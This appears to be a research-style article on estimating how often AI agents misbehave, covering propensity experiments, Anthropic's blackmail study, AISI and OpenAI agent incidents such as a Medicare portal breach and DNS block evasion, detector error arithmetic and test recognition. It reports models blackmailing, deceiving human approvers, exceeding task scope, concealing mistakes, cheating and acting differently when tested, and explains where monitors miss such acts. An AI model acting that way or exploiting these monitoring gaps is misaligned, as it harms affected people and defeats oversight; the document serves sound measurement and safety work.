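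A harder test is whether such ratings help predict behaviour on other tasks. For each model, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which questions the model would answer correctly, given ratings of the 18 abilities each question required. A second classifier also received ratings of the propensities involved. The researchers scored both classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5.

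Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used six existing sets of questions, none designed around a propensity. When the classifiers predicted results on a set left out of their training, the extra ratings raised the score by 0.019 on average, with gains for ten of the twelve models (p = 0.0068). When the classifiers had trained on other questions from the same sets, the gain was 0.0015, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Propensities therefore added only a little information. Exam questions may be a poor test of their effect, because a law-school admission test, for example, gives propensities little chance to influence a model's answers. The researchers expect propensities to matter more in long agent tasks, which they did not test.

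### Changing one feature at a time

In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), studied behaviour closer to the database deletion. They built 11 simulated settings, some of them variations on one another, in which a model could do something people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could suppress a recommendation to discontinue the assistant. In another, a spam filter could hide a security alert about AI. The team calls such acts "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned" because a misunderstanding could explain many of them.

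The team varied 12 features of these settings at random and independently of one another. Six were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal of its own. They included a conflict between the model's goal and the humans' aims, a threat to replace the model, and human review of its actions. The other six, chosen for comparison, included explicit instructions, the date, and the amount of irrelevant material. The team collected 628,653 runs from 23 models, and language models judged each run against a specific description of the unsanctioned act. To these results they fitted

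P(unsanctioned act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁ − … − c₁₂))

where b is a baseline for the model and setting, and each c is the effect of one feature. Adding c to the sum multiplies the odds by e^c, as a level of pressure did for models A and B. An advantage of using odds is that a rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 33% to 50% count as about the same change, since both roughly double the odds.

Four features had the largest effects. Two were strategic features: giving the model a goal, and putting that goal in conflict with what the humans wanted. The other two were instructions to avoid acts that people would disapprove of and instructions to act independently rather than consult someone. According to AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a goal and a conflict each raised the odds by a factor of roughly 1.5. Strategic features accounted for about half of the explained variation,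 and for between 30% and 70% in most models. AISI notes that testing other features might have given a different split, so the figure of one half may not hold generally.

The agents' willingness to take the unsanctioned action depended little on whether it would work. Järviniemi and colleagues count this as some evidence against strongly goal-driven behaviour, because an agent that chose its actions for their results should have been sensitive to the chance of success. They add that their scenarios described conflicts and threats at length but often mentioned that chance only subtly.

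Large effects can also have innocent explanations. The most recent Claude models in the study reacted especially strongly to goal conflict, mainly in a scenario where a user asks for an email opposing a hasty purchase of computer chips. In the transcripts, these models often failed to send the email because they had stopped to ask the user for clarification. The study scored this as unsanctioned because the decision was urgent, but many employers would welcome it.

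The equation also assumes that each feature multiplies the odds by the same factor regardless of the other features. If a danger came only from a combination, such as a credential error with a powerful token nearby, the equation would show two separate, weaker effects.

In the first versions of the settings, the models typically did nothing unsanctioned, so the researchers changed the scenarios until some did. This can produce a circular result. Suppose a tester writes a scenario in which a model faces replacement, and rewords it until the model misbehaves. The tester then removes the threat, and the model misbehaves less often. Almost any change might have lowered the rate, because the tester kept that wording for working with the threat in place, so the drop isn't good evidence that the model was protecting itself. To avoid this problem, the team tested its revisions on random combinations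 of features and randomly chosen models. This makes the comparison between features fairer, but, as the team acknowledges, it doesn't make the scenarios typical of real use.

### The blackmail study

The best-known propensity experiment has the same weakness, but more severe. In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. Each model had access to a fictional company's emails and could send messages without human approval (Zeff 2025, *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*). In the main scenario, the model was due to be replaced and came across emails showing that an employee was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail.

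Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, according to a chart reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison. Some models blackmailed much less often in adapted versions of the test. Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail*, a short digest, gives 9% for OpenAI's o3, 1% for o4-mini and 12% for Llama 4 Maverick. Because the scenario changed along with the model, these figures don't show that o4-mini was less inclined to blackmail than Claude Opus 4.

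Anthropic did not present the high rates as a forecast. Zeff reported at the time that the company considered blackmail unlikely and uncommon. That view is consistent with the 96% rate, which is an estimate of P(B|c), the probability of blackmail in one context c. The rate in use also depends on D(c), the share of real sessions that resemble that context, which the experiment did not measure.

A month later, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) made this objection to research on AI "scheming" in general, the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. The paper argues that the blackmail study shows models can produce harmful behaviour, but reveals relatively little about their propensity for it or how common it is in the real world. Anthropic itself says that the scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure.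 The paper compares a model in such a scenario to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster does not tell us how the actor behaves at home.

Their title refers to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers collected striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but did not count how often such combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee signed, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues want AI researchers to use similar counts and controls. They suggest, for example, testing whether a model wavers as much when given contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend as it does when given contradictory instructions about being shut down. If it does, the shutdown scenario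 has no effect of its own.

The AISI experiments, partly a response to this critique, support it in part but also show its limits. Goals and goal conflicts raised the rate of unsanctioned acts in 92% of the cases where they had a clear effect, across many models and settings. A quirk of one scenario would not produce such a regular pattern. Threats to the model, which are central to the blackmail scenario, had less consistent effects. But because AISI also had to adjust its scenarios to get any unsanctioned acts, the pattern does not show how often they occur in ordinary use.

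One possible reply to the prevalence objection is that even a very rare behaviour can matter when enough people use a system. Suppose that one session in 100 million resembles the blackmail scenario closely enough to have the same effect, and that the model attempts blackmail in 96% of those sessions. A billion sessions a year would then include about ten attempts. If the act were irreversible, such as destroying a hospital's records, even one could be too many. This is a good reason to take a single severe case seriously without knowing its prevalence, and to limit what an agent can do in similar situations. But the figure of one in 100 million is invented, and if the true share is zero, there will be no attempts however many people use the system. Summerfield and colleagues ask for better methods because they think the risk may be serious.

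### Live internet, filters off

In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing for hacking skill acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. To find out the most the models could do, the testers had given them access to the live internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, which Voudouris and colleagues compare to a protective box around a fragile glass.

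AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

These runs fall between a staged test and real use, because the agents were in a test but some of the people they tried to deceive were real. The prevalence objection is also weaker here than against the blackmail study, because the testers were measuring hacking skill and had not adjusted the task to produce deception. The conditions were still far from ordinary. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible within its intended scope, which gave the agents a strong incentive to exceed it. The instructions also did not rule out deceiving people, and explicit instructions were among the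 strongest influences in the AISI experiments. Neither explanation is sufficient, since some agents exceeded the scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for Mythos 5's rate would be about 10% to 36%. But one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity. The nine runs are therefore weaker evidence about the model's propensity than nine separate decisions would be.

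Stokel-Walker's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes two experts on the incident. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute stresses how the task was set up, saying, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." On her view, talk of agents going rogue obscures the human decisions that made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming, thinks people should take the incident extremely seriously. Similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers, all with strong commercial reasons to prevent it, which suggests to him that it is hard to remove. The two views are compatible, because Mitchell is describing how strong the incentive was and Hobbhahn is describing how readily models respond to such incentives. Finding out how much each matters would require repeating the task with weaker incentives and clearer rules.

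AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts, or how far the agents believed the situation was a fictional test. It is checking past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. The figure of 10 runs in 122 comes from the one evaluation that set off an alarm, so it probably overstates how often agents do this across all of AISI's tests.

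## Observed behaviour: what records of real use show

Estimating how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use requires records of that use. The estimate is k/n, where k is the number of cases detected and n is the number of sessions checked, and both numbers must come from those records. Developers hold most of the records and decide what to look for, which part of the traffic to check, and what to publish.

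### Judges, samples and alarms

Popular chatbots have far more conversations than people could read, so developers use language models to read them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes one such method at OpenAI. Models searched past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow this, for places where the user's mood got worse, then tried to work out whether ChatGPT had done something wrong to cause it. Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's written rules for its models.

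In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted whole rows, without asking first or providing a backup. The user ran it and complained that all the data had gone. Without that complaint, the mistake would have been hard to detect, because the macro did what one reading of the request called for.

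The judges also found some failures that users seemed to have missed. But the search starts from a change of mood, so it will tend to overlook failures that leave the user happy, such as a false answer the user wanted to hear. "Twice as likely" also leaves the actual rate unknown, since it could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 20%. The count also depends on the judge. On an expert-labelled test set, GPT-5 was better at finding the real failures than o3, which was better than o1. A company that upgrades its judge may therefore record more misbehaviour even if nothing else has changed.

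In a second method, a model labels each record and researchers see only the totals for large groups, which protects privacy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) applied this method to a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build products on Claude. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running a command or sending a message. About 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard.

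Anthropic can't reliably link these calls into sessions, so the share of sessions with an irreversible call can't be worked out from the 0.8%. If every session had 100 calls, that share could be anywhere from 0.8%, if the irreversible calls filled whole sessions, to 80%, if no session had more than one. Judging whether a customer wanted a database deleted may also require seeing the earlier steps of the session. Anthropic adds that it can't tell which actions were simulated, and that its privacy rules prevent anyone from checking Claude's labels against the underlying data.

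Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding tool, and has analysed about 400,000 of them, from about 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. The sample is large enough to be useful, but it covers only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software work. Experienced users interrupt Claude in about 9% of turns, but this rate doesn't measure misbehaviour, since people often interrupt to supply missing information or because they already have what they need.

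Developers also monitor agents as they work. OpenAI's customer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes a system that reads an agent's reasoning and actions and checks whether the agent has understood its instructions, for example before or after a destructive change. The system can stop the conversation, but it runs alongside the agent, so an action may finish before the system flags it, especially one as quick as a nine-second deletion. OpenAI warns that a flag means only that somebody should review the action, and that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work. Requests sent through OpenAI's Chat Completions interface aren't monitored by this system, so they shouldn't be counted in n.

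### Published rates

The clearest published rates with denominators are for distress among ChatGPT's users, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reported another pair of rates, from training. When a task involves more text than a model can take in at once, the model writes a summary and continues from that. OpenAI's monitors detected that some summaries contained instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from the user.

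| What the developer counted | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | 0.07% | users active in a given week |
| The same signs | 0.01% | messages |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | users active in a given week |
| Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | messages |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | users active in a given week |
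| The same signs | 0.03% | messages |
| Apparently irreversible actions (Anthropic) | 0.8% | tool calls |
| Summaries with instructions to conceal, GPT-5.6 Sol (Mediafax) | 2.15% | monitored summaries in training |
| The same, GPT-6 Astra | 0.27% | monitored summaries in training |

The choice of denominator can change a figure severalfold. The share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages that do, because a user who sends dozens of messages in a week is counted even if only one is flagged.

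None of these figures measures how often a model misbehaves when customers use it. The first six describe users, and an irreversible action, such as sending an email, may be what the customer wanted. OpenAI published only a relative change for ChatGPT's own conduct in sensitive conversations in real traffic. It estimated that an update cut undesired responses by 65% to 80%. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI also gave absolute scores on test conversations, such as 92% compliance on mental health, up from 27%, but it chose difficult conversations and says that their error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI's comparison of forecast and realised rates of undesired behaviour comes closer to what a buyer would want.

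### What a detector does to a rate

Suppose that 100,000 conversations include 10 real cases of a behaviour. A detector catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, which sounds accurate. Rounded to whole conversations, the result is:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless conversations | 100 | 99,890 | 99,990 |
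| Total | 108 | 99,892 | 100,000 |

Only about one flag in 14 is correct, and the flag rate (0.108%) is nearly eleven times the true rate (0.01%). OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

If we know the detector's error rates, we can correct for them. Let p be the true rate, t the share of real cases that the detector catches (the true-positive rate), and e the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags (the false-positive rate). The flag rate f is the sum of the correct and incorrect flags:

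f = p × t + (1 − p) × e

Solving for p gives

p = (f − e) / (t − e)

In the example, the unrounded flag rate is 0.0010799, so p = (0.0010799 − 0.001) / (0.8 − 0.001) = 0.0001, which is the right answer. But for a rare behaviour, f and e are nearly equal, and a small error in e can be larger than the whole difference between them. With the same flags, the estimate changes as follows:

| False-positive rate used in the correction | Estimated cases in 100,000 |
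|---|---|
| 0.05% | 73 |
| 0.09% | 23 |
| 0.10% (the true value) | 10 |
| 0.11% | −3 |

For a common behaviour, the same error hardly matters. If 10,000 of the 100,000 conversations were real cases, using 0.11% instead of 0.10% would give an estimate of 9,989.

The number of false flags would also vary by chance, by about 20 either way between samples of this size, which is more than the eight correct flags. A larger sample reduces this variation but doesn't correct a wrong value for e. Establishing that e is 0.1%, to within 0.01 of a percentage point at 95% confidence, would take about 380,000 conversations that someone had already confirmed to be harmless. Even with e known that precisely, the estimate could be anywhere from −3 to 23.

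It is usually better to have people read the flagged conversations. If they confirm eight of the 108, dividing by 0.8 gives 10 without needing to know e. The 0.8 is then the hardest part to check, because the flags contain no information about the cases the detector missed. A reviewer who read 1,000 unflagged conversations at random would have about a 98% chance of finding neither of the two missed cases. Developers can plant known cases in the traffic and count how many the detector catches, but the result applies only to similar cases. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle, spread over several messages or hidden in an otherwise ordinary conversation. Planted cases that are too obvious would therefore make a detector look better than it is.

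This arithmetic makes some of the published rates less certain than they look. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.01% of ordinary messages could produce OpenAI's message rate for psychosis and mania even if there were no real cases. False positives are very unlikely to explain the whole rate, given how many people use ChatGPT, but OpenAI did not give its detectors' error rates with the figures. It warned that small differences in measurement can significantly change the figures.

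The measured rate of concealment in training fell eightfold from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.2% of honest summaries from each model, the true fall would be about 28-fold. If the monitor was worse at recognising Astra's way of concealing things than Sol's, the true fall would be smaller and might be zero.

All these corrections assume that people agree on what counts as a real case. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, argue more generally that sorting a model's answers into categories is part of the measurement and needs its own validation.

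### Incident reports

Users and outside researchers find failures that automated monitoring misses, and a well-documented report can establish that a behaviour occurred. As with the PocketOS deletion, we can't calculate a rate because the number of uses, n, is unknown. The number of reported cases, k, is also unreliable, because reports reach a list for reasons that have little to do with how common the behaviour is.

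OpenAI set up a page of incidents after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The page listed 19 incidents by mid-October, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI says that its reports are individual cases and not a measure of frequency, as Mediafax noted, and its selection rule explains why. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) says that the company gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions. This rule is sensible if the aim is to help other developers learn, but under it a familiar behaviour could become more common while appearing on the page less often.

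METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, two from companies that reported anonymously, and 24 from public documents, which METR believes mostly describe real use. Of those 24, 21 come from Anthropic's published reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may just have described more cases in enough detail for METR to include them, so these counts are not a reliable measure of whether Claude misbehaves more often than OpenAI's models.

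Some incident lists include entries that aren't events in use. OECD's *AI Misalignment Leads to Harmful and Violent Outputs in Language Models* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, is based on a news article about a research finding. The OECD classes it as a "hazard", meaning harm could plausibly follow, and notes that nobody has reported any. Anyone who counted every entry in the monitor as a harmful event would wrongly include this research finding.

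### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives an exact chronology, based on documents released to the Australian parliament in November. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare site's server, where it read parts of the internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

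| Date in eastern Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
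| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

Some accounts give the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that OpenAI took "way too long" to tell the government. OpenAI's warning went unread for a day and a half because the company had sent it to a mailbox for tips from the public.

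The first 54 days matter most for counting incidents. At the end of June, OpenAI's list of known breaches did not include this one, so someone at the company who checked it could have reported in good faith that no agent had broken into a government website. OpenAI found the breach only because it went back over what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

Other incidents had similar delays. Forlini reported that the four incidents OpenAI disclosed in the week of 16 October had all happened in June, and that the company had not known about three of them until August or September. With delays like these, the most recent months will always appear to have had fewer incidents than they did. An apparent fall since the summer could be real, or it could be because some incidents have not been found yet. A fair comparison would allow the same time for discovery in each month,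 for example by counting only incidents found within 90 days of happening.

### "No such behaviour has been seen in deployment"

Companies could have made this statement about breaches of government websites before the Medicare case. They could still make it afterwards on a narrow meaning of "deployment", because the agent was internal to OpenAI and no customer was using it. But the website was real, and a reader who took the statement to mean that no such website had been breached would be wrong. Even if "deployment" covers every system that can affect outsiders, the statement is good evidence that something hasn't happened only if three premises hold.

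METR notes that none of the agents in its 44 cases took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue, and METR says it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

Detection can also fail without any concealment. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got round a block on outside access by using DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to reach a public chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitor caught this within about 15 minutes. When OpenAI looked for similar cases, it found some that the monitor had flagged less severely than expected. In some alerts, the agent's failure to get the information it was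 looking for had counted as a sign that it had not got past the block, although its requests had reached outside services. Automated graders can also be unreliable. Forlini reports that on 6 October one of OpenAI's grading models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

Even a capable monitor finds nothing in traffic it doesn't cover. OpenAI extended its misalignment monitoring to all evaluation and reinforcement-learning traffic (training in which a model learns from rewards) only in response to the incidents of 2026. Its mood-based search covers only users who allow it, and its monitoring of customers' agents leaves out one interface. A careful report that nothing was found would say which traffic the company examined, for which period, and with what detector.

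AI companies may not publicly disclose incidents involving their own agents. In September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective documented about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode publicly. The company later described its disclosures up to that point as ad hoc and less frequent than ideal.

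OpenAI's new rules are an improvement. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and the company promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. More complex cases can take longer, particularly those involving third parties, such as the Medicare breach. The public still depends on OpenAI's willingness to report incidents unless the law requires it to.

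The premises can each seem fairly safe but together give weak support. Suppose each has an 80% chance of holding for any one event, given that the ones before it hold. The event then has about a 51% chance of becoming public. If three such events had happened independently, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 12%, so hearing about none would be moderate evidence that three had not happened. If each premise had only a 50% chance of holding, the chance of hearing about none would rise to 67%.

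Events are often not detected independently, because the same gap in monitoring can hide many of them. If every deletion went through an interface that nobody monitored, and no customer complained, the record would be as clean after a thousand deletions as after none. When a company has examined traffic with a detector of known quality, a clean record can put an upper limit on the true rate of events in that traffic. The limit's tightness depends mainly on the number of sessions.

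## Inferring deployed behaviour from tests before release

Before release, a developer has test results for a model but no record of its use. To predict from those results what customers will see, the developer needs an assumption about how the tests relate to real use. Published test results often omit this assumption.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a short counterexample, restated here for the database agent, that shows why the premise is needed. Let Q(c) be the share of test runs with context c, just as D(c) is the share of real use. Suppose the agent deletes the database when, and only when, a powerful token lies in a nearby file. If one test run in a million has such a token, a company that runs 1,000 tests will almost certainly see no deletion. If 99% of real sessions have one, the agent will delete the database in 99% of them. However many tests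 the company runs, sessions with a token could be rare enough in Q for the tests to miss them, so a clean result on Q alone sets no limit on the deletion rate under D.

One premise that would close the gap is that no context is more than w times as common in use as in the tests, so that D(c) ≤ w × Q(c) for every c. Then

R = the sum of D(c) × P(B|c) ≤ w × the sum of Q(c) × P(B|c)

and the rate in use is at most w times the rate in the tests. If the test rate is at most 0.1% and w is 5, the rate in use is at most 0.5%. In the counterexample, w is 990,000 and the limit is useless.

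The inference also requires P(B|c), the probability of behaviour B in context c, to be the same in testing and deployment. A test run and a real session therefore share a context only if everything that affects the agent is the same, including its instructions, its tools, and any sign that it is in a test.

### Different inputs

Kaur compared two well-known safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with ordinary chat. The benchmarks are public sets of harmful requests, and the chat sample was 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One measure of similarity compared the words used, and the other used a neural network to compare whole sentences. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second. The averages between benchmark prompts and real queries were 0.057 and 0.055.

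These figures are a good reason not to take the linking premise for granted, but they give no estimate of w. As Kaur points out, the real queries come from ordinary use, so AdvBench could be far from everyday chat and still close to what attackers type. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this. A narrow set of prompts will also have a low average similarity to a very varied one, even if the varied set contains every prompt in the narrow one. And a model may treat two requests alike even though they share few words.

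Many safety tests also stop after one message and one reply. In a paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that such tests can miss what happens as a conversation develops. The paper's example, according to Business Standard, is a user who gradually presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative who needs a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they reveal a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having another model play the user, so that the user's messages respond to the tested model's replies, and failing the tested model if any of its replies is inappropriate.

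Under that rule, a longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail, so two models' failure rates are comparable only if their conversations were about equally long. Using a simulated user to predict deployed behaviour also assumes that it pushes the model as real people would.

### Different instructions

Customers write many of the instructions that an agent works under, and the developer's tests may not include similar ones. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a Hong Kong asset management firm with 38 staff, where an agent running deepseek-chat had to email quarterly results to clients. Only 14 of the 415 invented contacts were eligible, because recipients had to be current clients and professional investors who had agreed to marketing.

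In one set of runs, the agent's standing instructions listed these conditions. In the other, they described the agent's job only as helping the team with client communications and quarterly reporting. In both sets, a simulated manager complained up to six times that too few people were getting the email, but never named a group to add or lifted a condition.

| Standing instructions | Runs with a search beyond the eligible contacts | Runs with emails to ineligible people | Most recipients in a run |
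|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions listed | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 31 |
| Conditions left out | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 220 |

The paper's abstract gives two runs in 15 for the first row, but that figure comes from runs with only three complaints. Even with the fairer figure of four runs, a gap this wide would occur by chance in about one in 400 such experiments. In the worst run, there was no proof that 131 of the 220 recipients had agreed to marketing, which makes emailing them an offence in Hong Kong.

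Which condition the agent dropped also depended on the firm's records. With one set of records, it dropped the condition about professional investors and kept the one about consent. With another, where dropping the investor condition would have raised the pool only from 8 people to 19, it dropped the consent condition in all 15 runs and got a pool of 140. Voroshilov concludes that the agent drops whichever condition it gains most by dropping. But in the first set, too, dropping the consent condition would have added more people than dropping the investor condition did, so the agent may drop consent only when dropping the other condition would add few people. On either reading, two firms could give the same agent the same instructions and see it break different rules.

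Voroshilov calls the result an existence proof, not an estimate of how often agents do this. The firm is fictional, and he scored the runs alone and has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance. The result still shows that the common inference from tests to deployed behaviour can fail, because a developer that tests an agent with complete instructions has measured P(B|c) for a context that some customers will never create.

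The pilot runs showed that a flaw in a test can make an agent look well behaved. The contact search returned records in the order a script had generated them, so a wider search brought up the fifty most compliant people first, and the agent could not have reached the ineligible ones whatever it tried. Voroshilov found the flaw only by checking for ways the simulation might be preventing the agent from misbehaving.

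### When a model recognises the test

A model may be able to tell that it is being tested even when the inputs and instructions are realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured this at OpenAI by comparing GPT-5.2's transcripts from six groups of ordinary tests with its real ChatGPT conversations. For the first measure, a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test.

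| Measure | Test transcripts | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that it is being tested for alignment | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how someone will check or grade its work | 0.84% to 76% | 0.12% |

The cues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The first row shows what the model can identify when asked, which is different from what it takes into account while working. The second row is closer to measuring the latter, but it is probably too low, because a model's written reasoning may leave out things that influence its answer.

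Recognising a test matters for forecasting if it changes what the model does. The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to avoid covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warns that part of such an improvement may come from models getting better at spotting tests.

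Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings with how they behaved in roughly similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and in 5% to 24% of real ones.

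A model's belief about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than the fact that it was a test. Attempts in which the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it assumed the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in the material. In the latter case, the models may have taken the warning itself for a planted instruction and ignored it. These figures are only correlations, but Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference to its success rate, whereas telling it the right purpose raised the rate substantially and telling it the wrong one lowered it substantially.

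OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (early December 2026) warns that a test may overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour in use, so adding a safety margin on one side is not enough. But the models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test still helped to rank them. This evidence is encouraging but not strong, because it covers only six models and the test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

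Newer models may behave differently simply because they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The post describes itself as very tentative. The added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the test's purpose is what matters.

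Discarding every run in which the model mentions a test would not remove the runs in which it recognised the test without saying so, and the remaining runs would over-represent scenarios that happen to look natural. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers currently believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

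### Replaying real conversations

If artificial tests have the wrong inputs and look like tests, a developer can use real conversations instead. OpenAI's deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues describe, does this in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new, unreleased model write the next reply.
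3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the list of categories and the instructions for the automated grader, and measure how often each category occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare.

The first step is meant to bring the w in the linking premise close to 1. It also removes most signs of a test. The replayed conversations scored within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on all three measures of evaluation awareness.

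The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, from sexual content to lying about tool use. The data came from users who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their conversations, and excluded business customers, API traffic, Codex and any conversation with an attached file. Forecasts for this traffic therefore don't cover coding agents on a customer's servers.

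The team first tested whether the method could predict which categories would get worse. They compared it with OpenAI's standard "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among the categories both methods covered, 13 changes between releases were at least 1.5-fold. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

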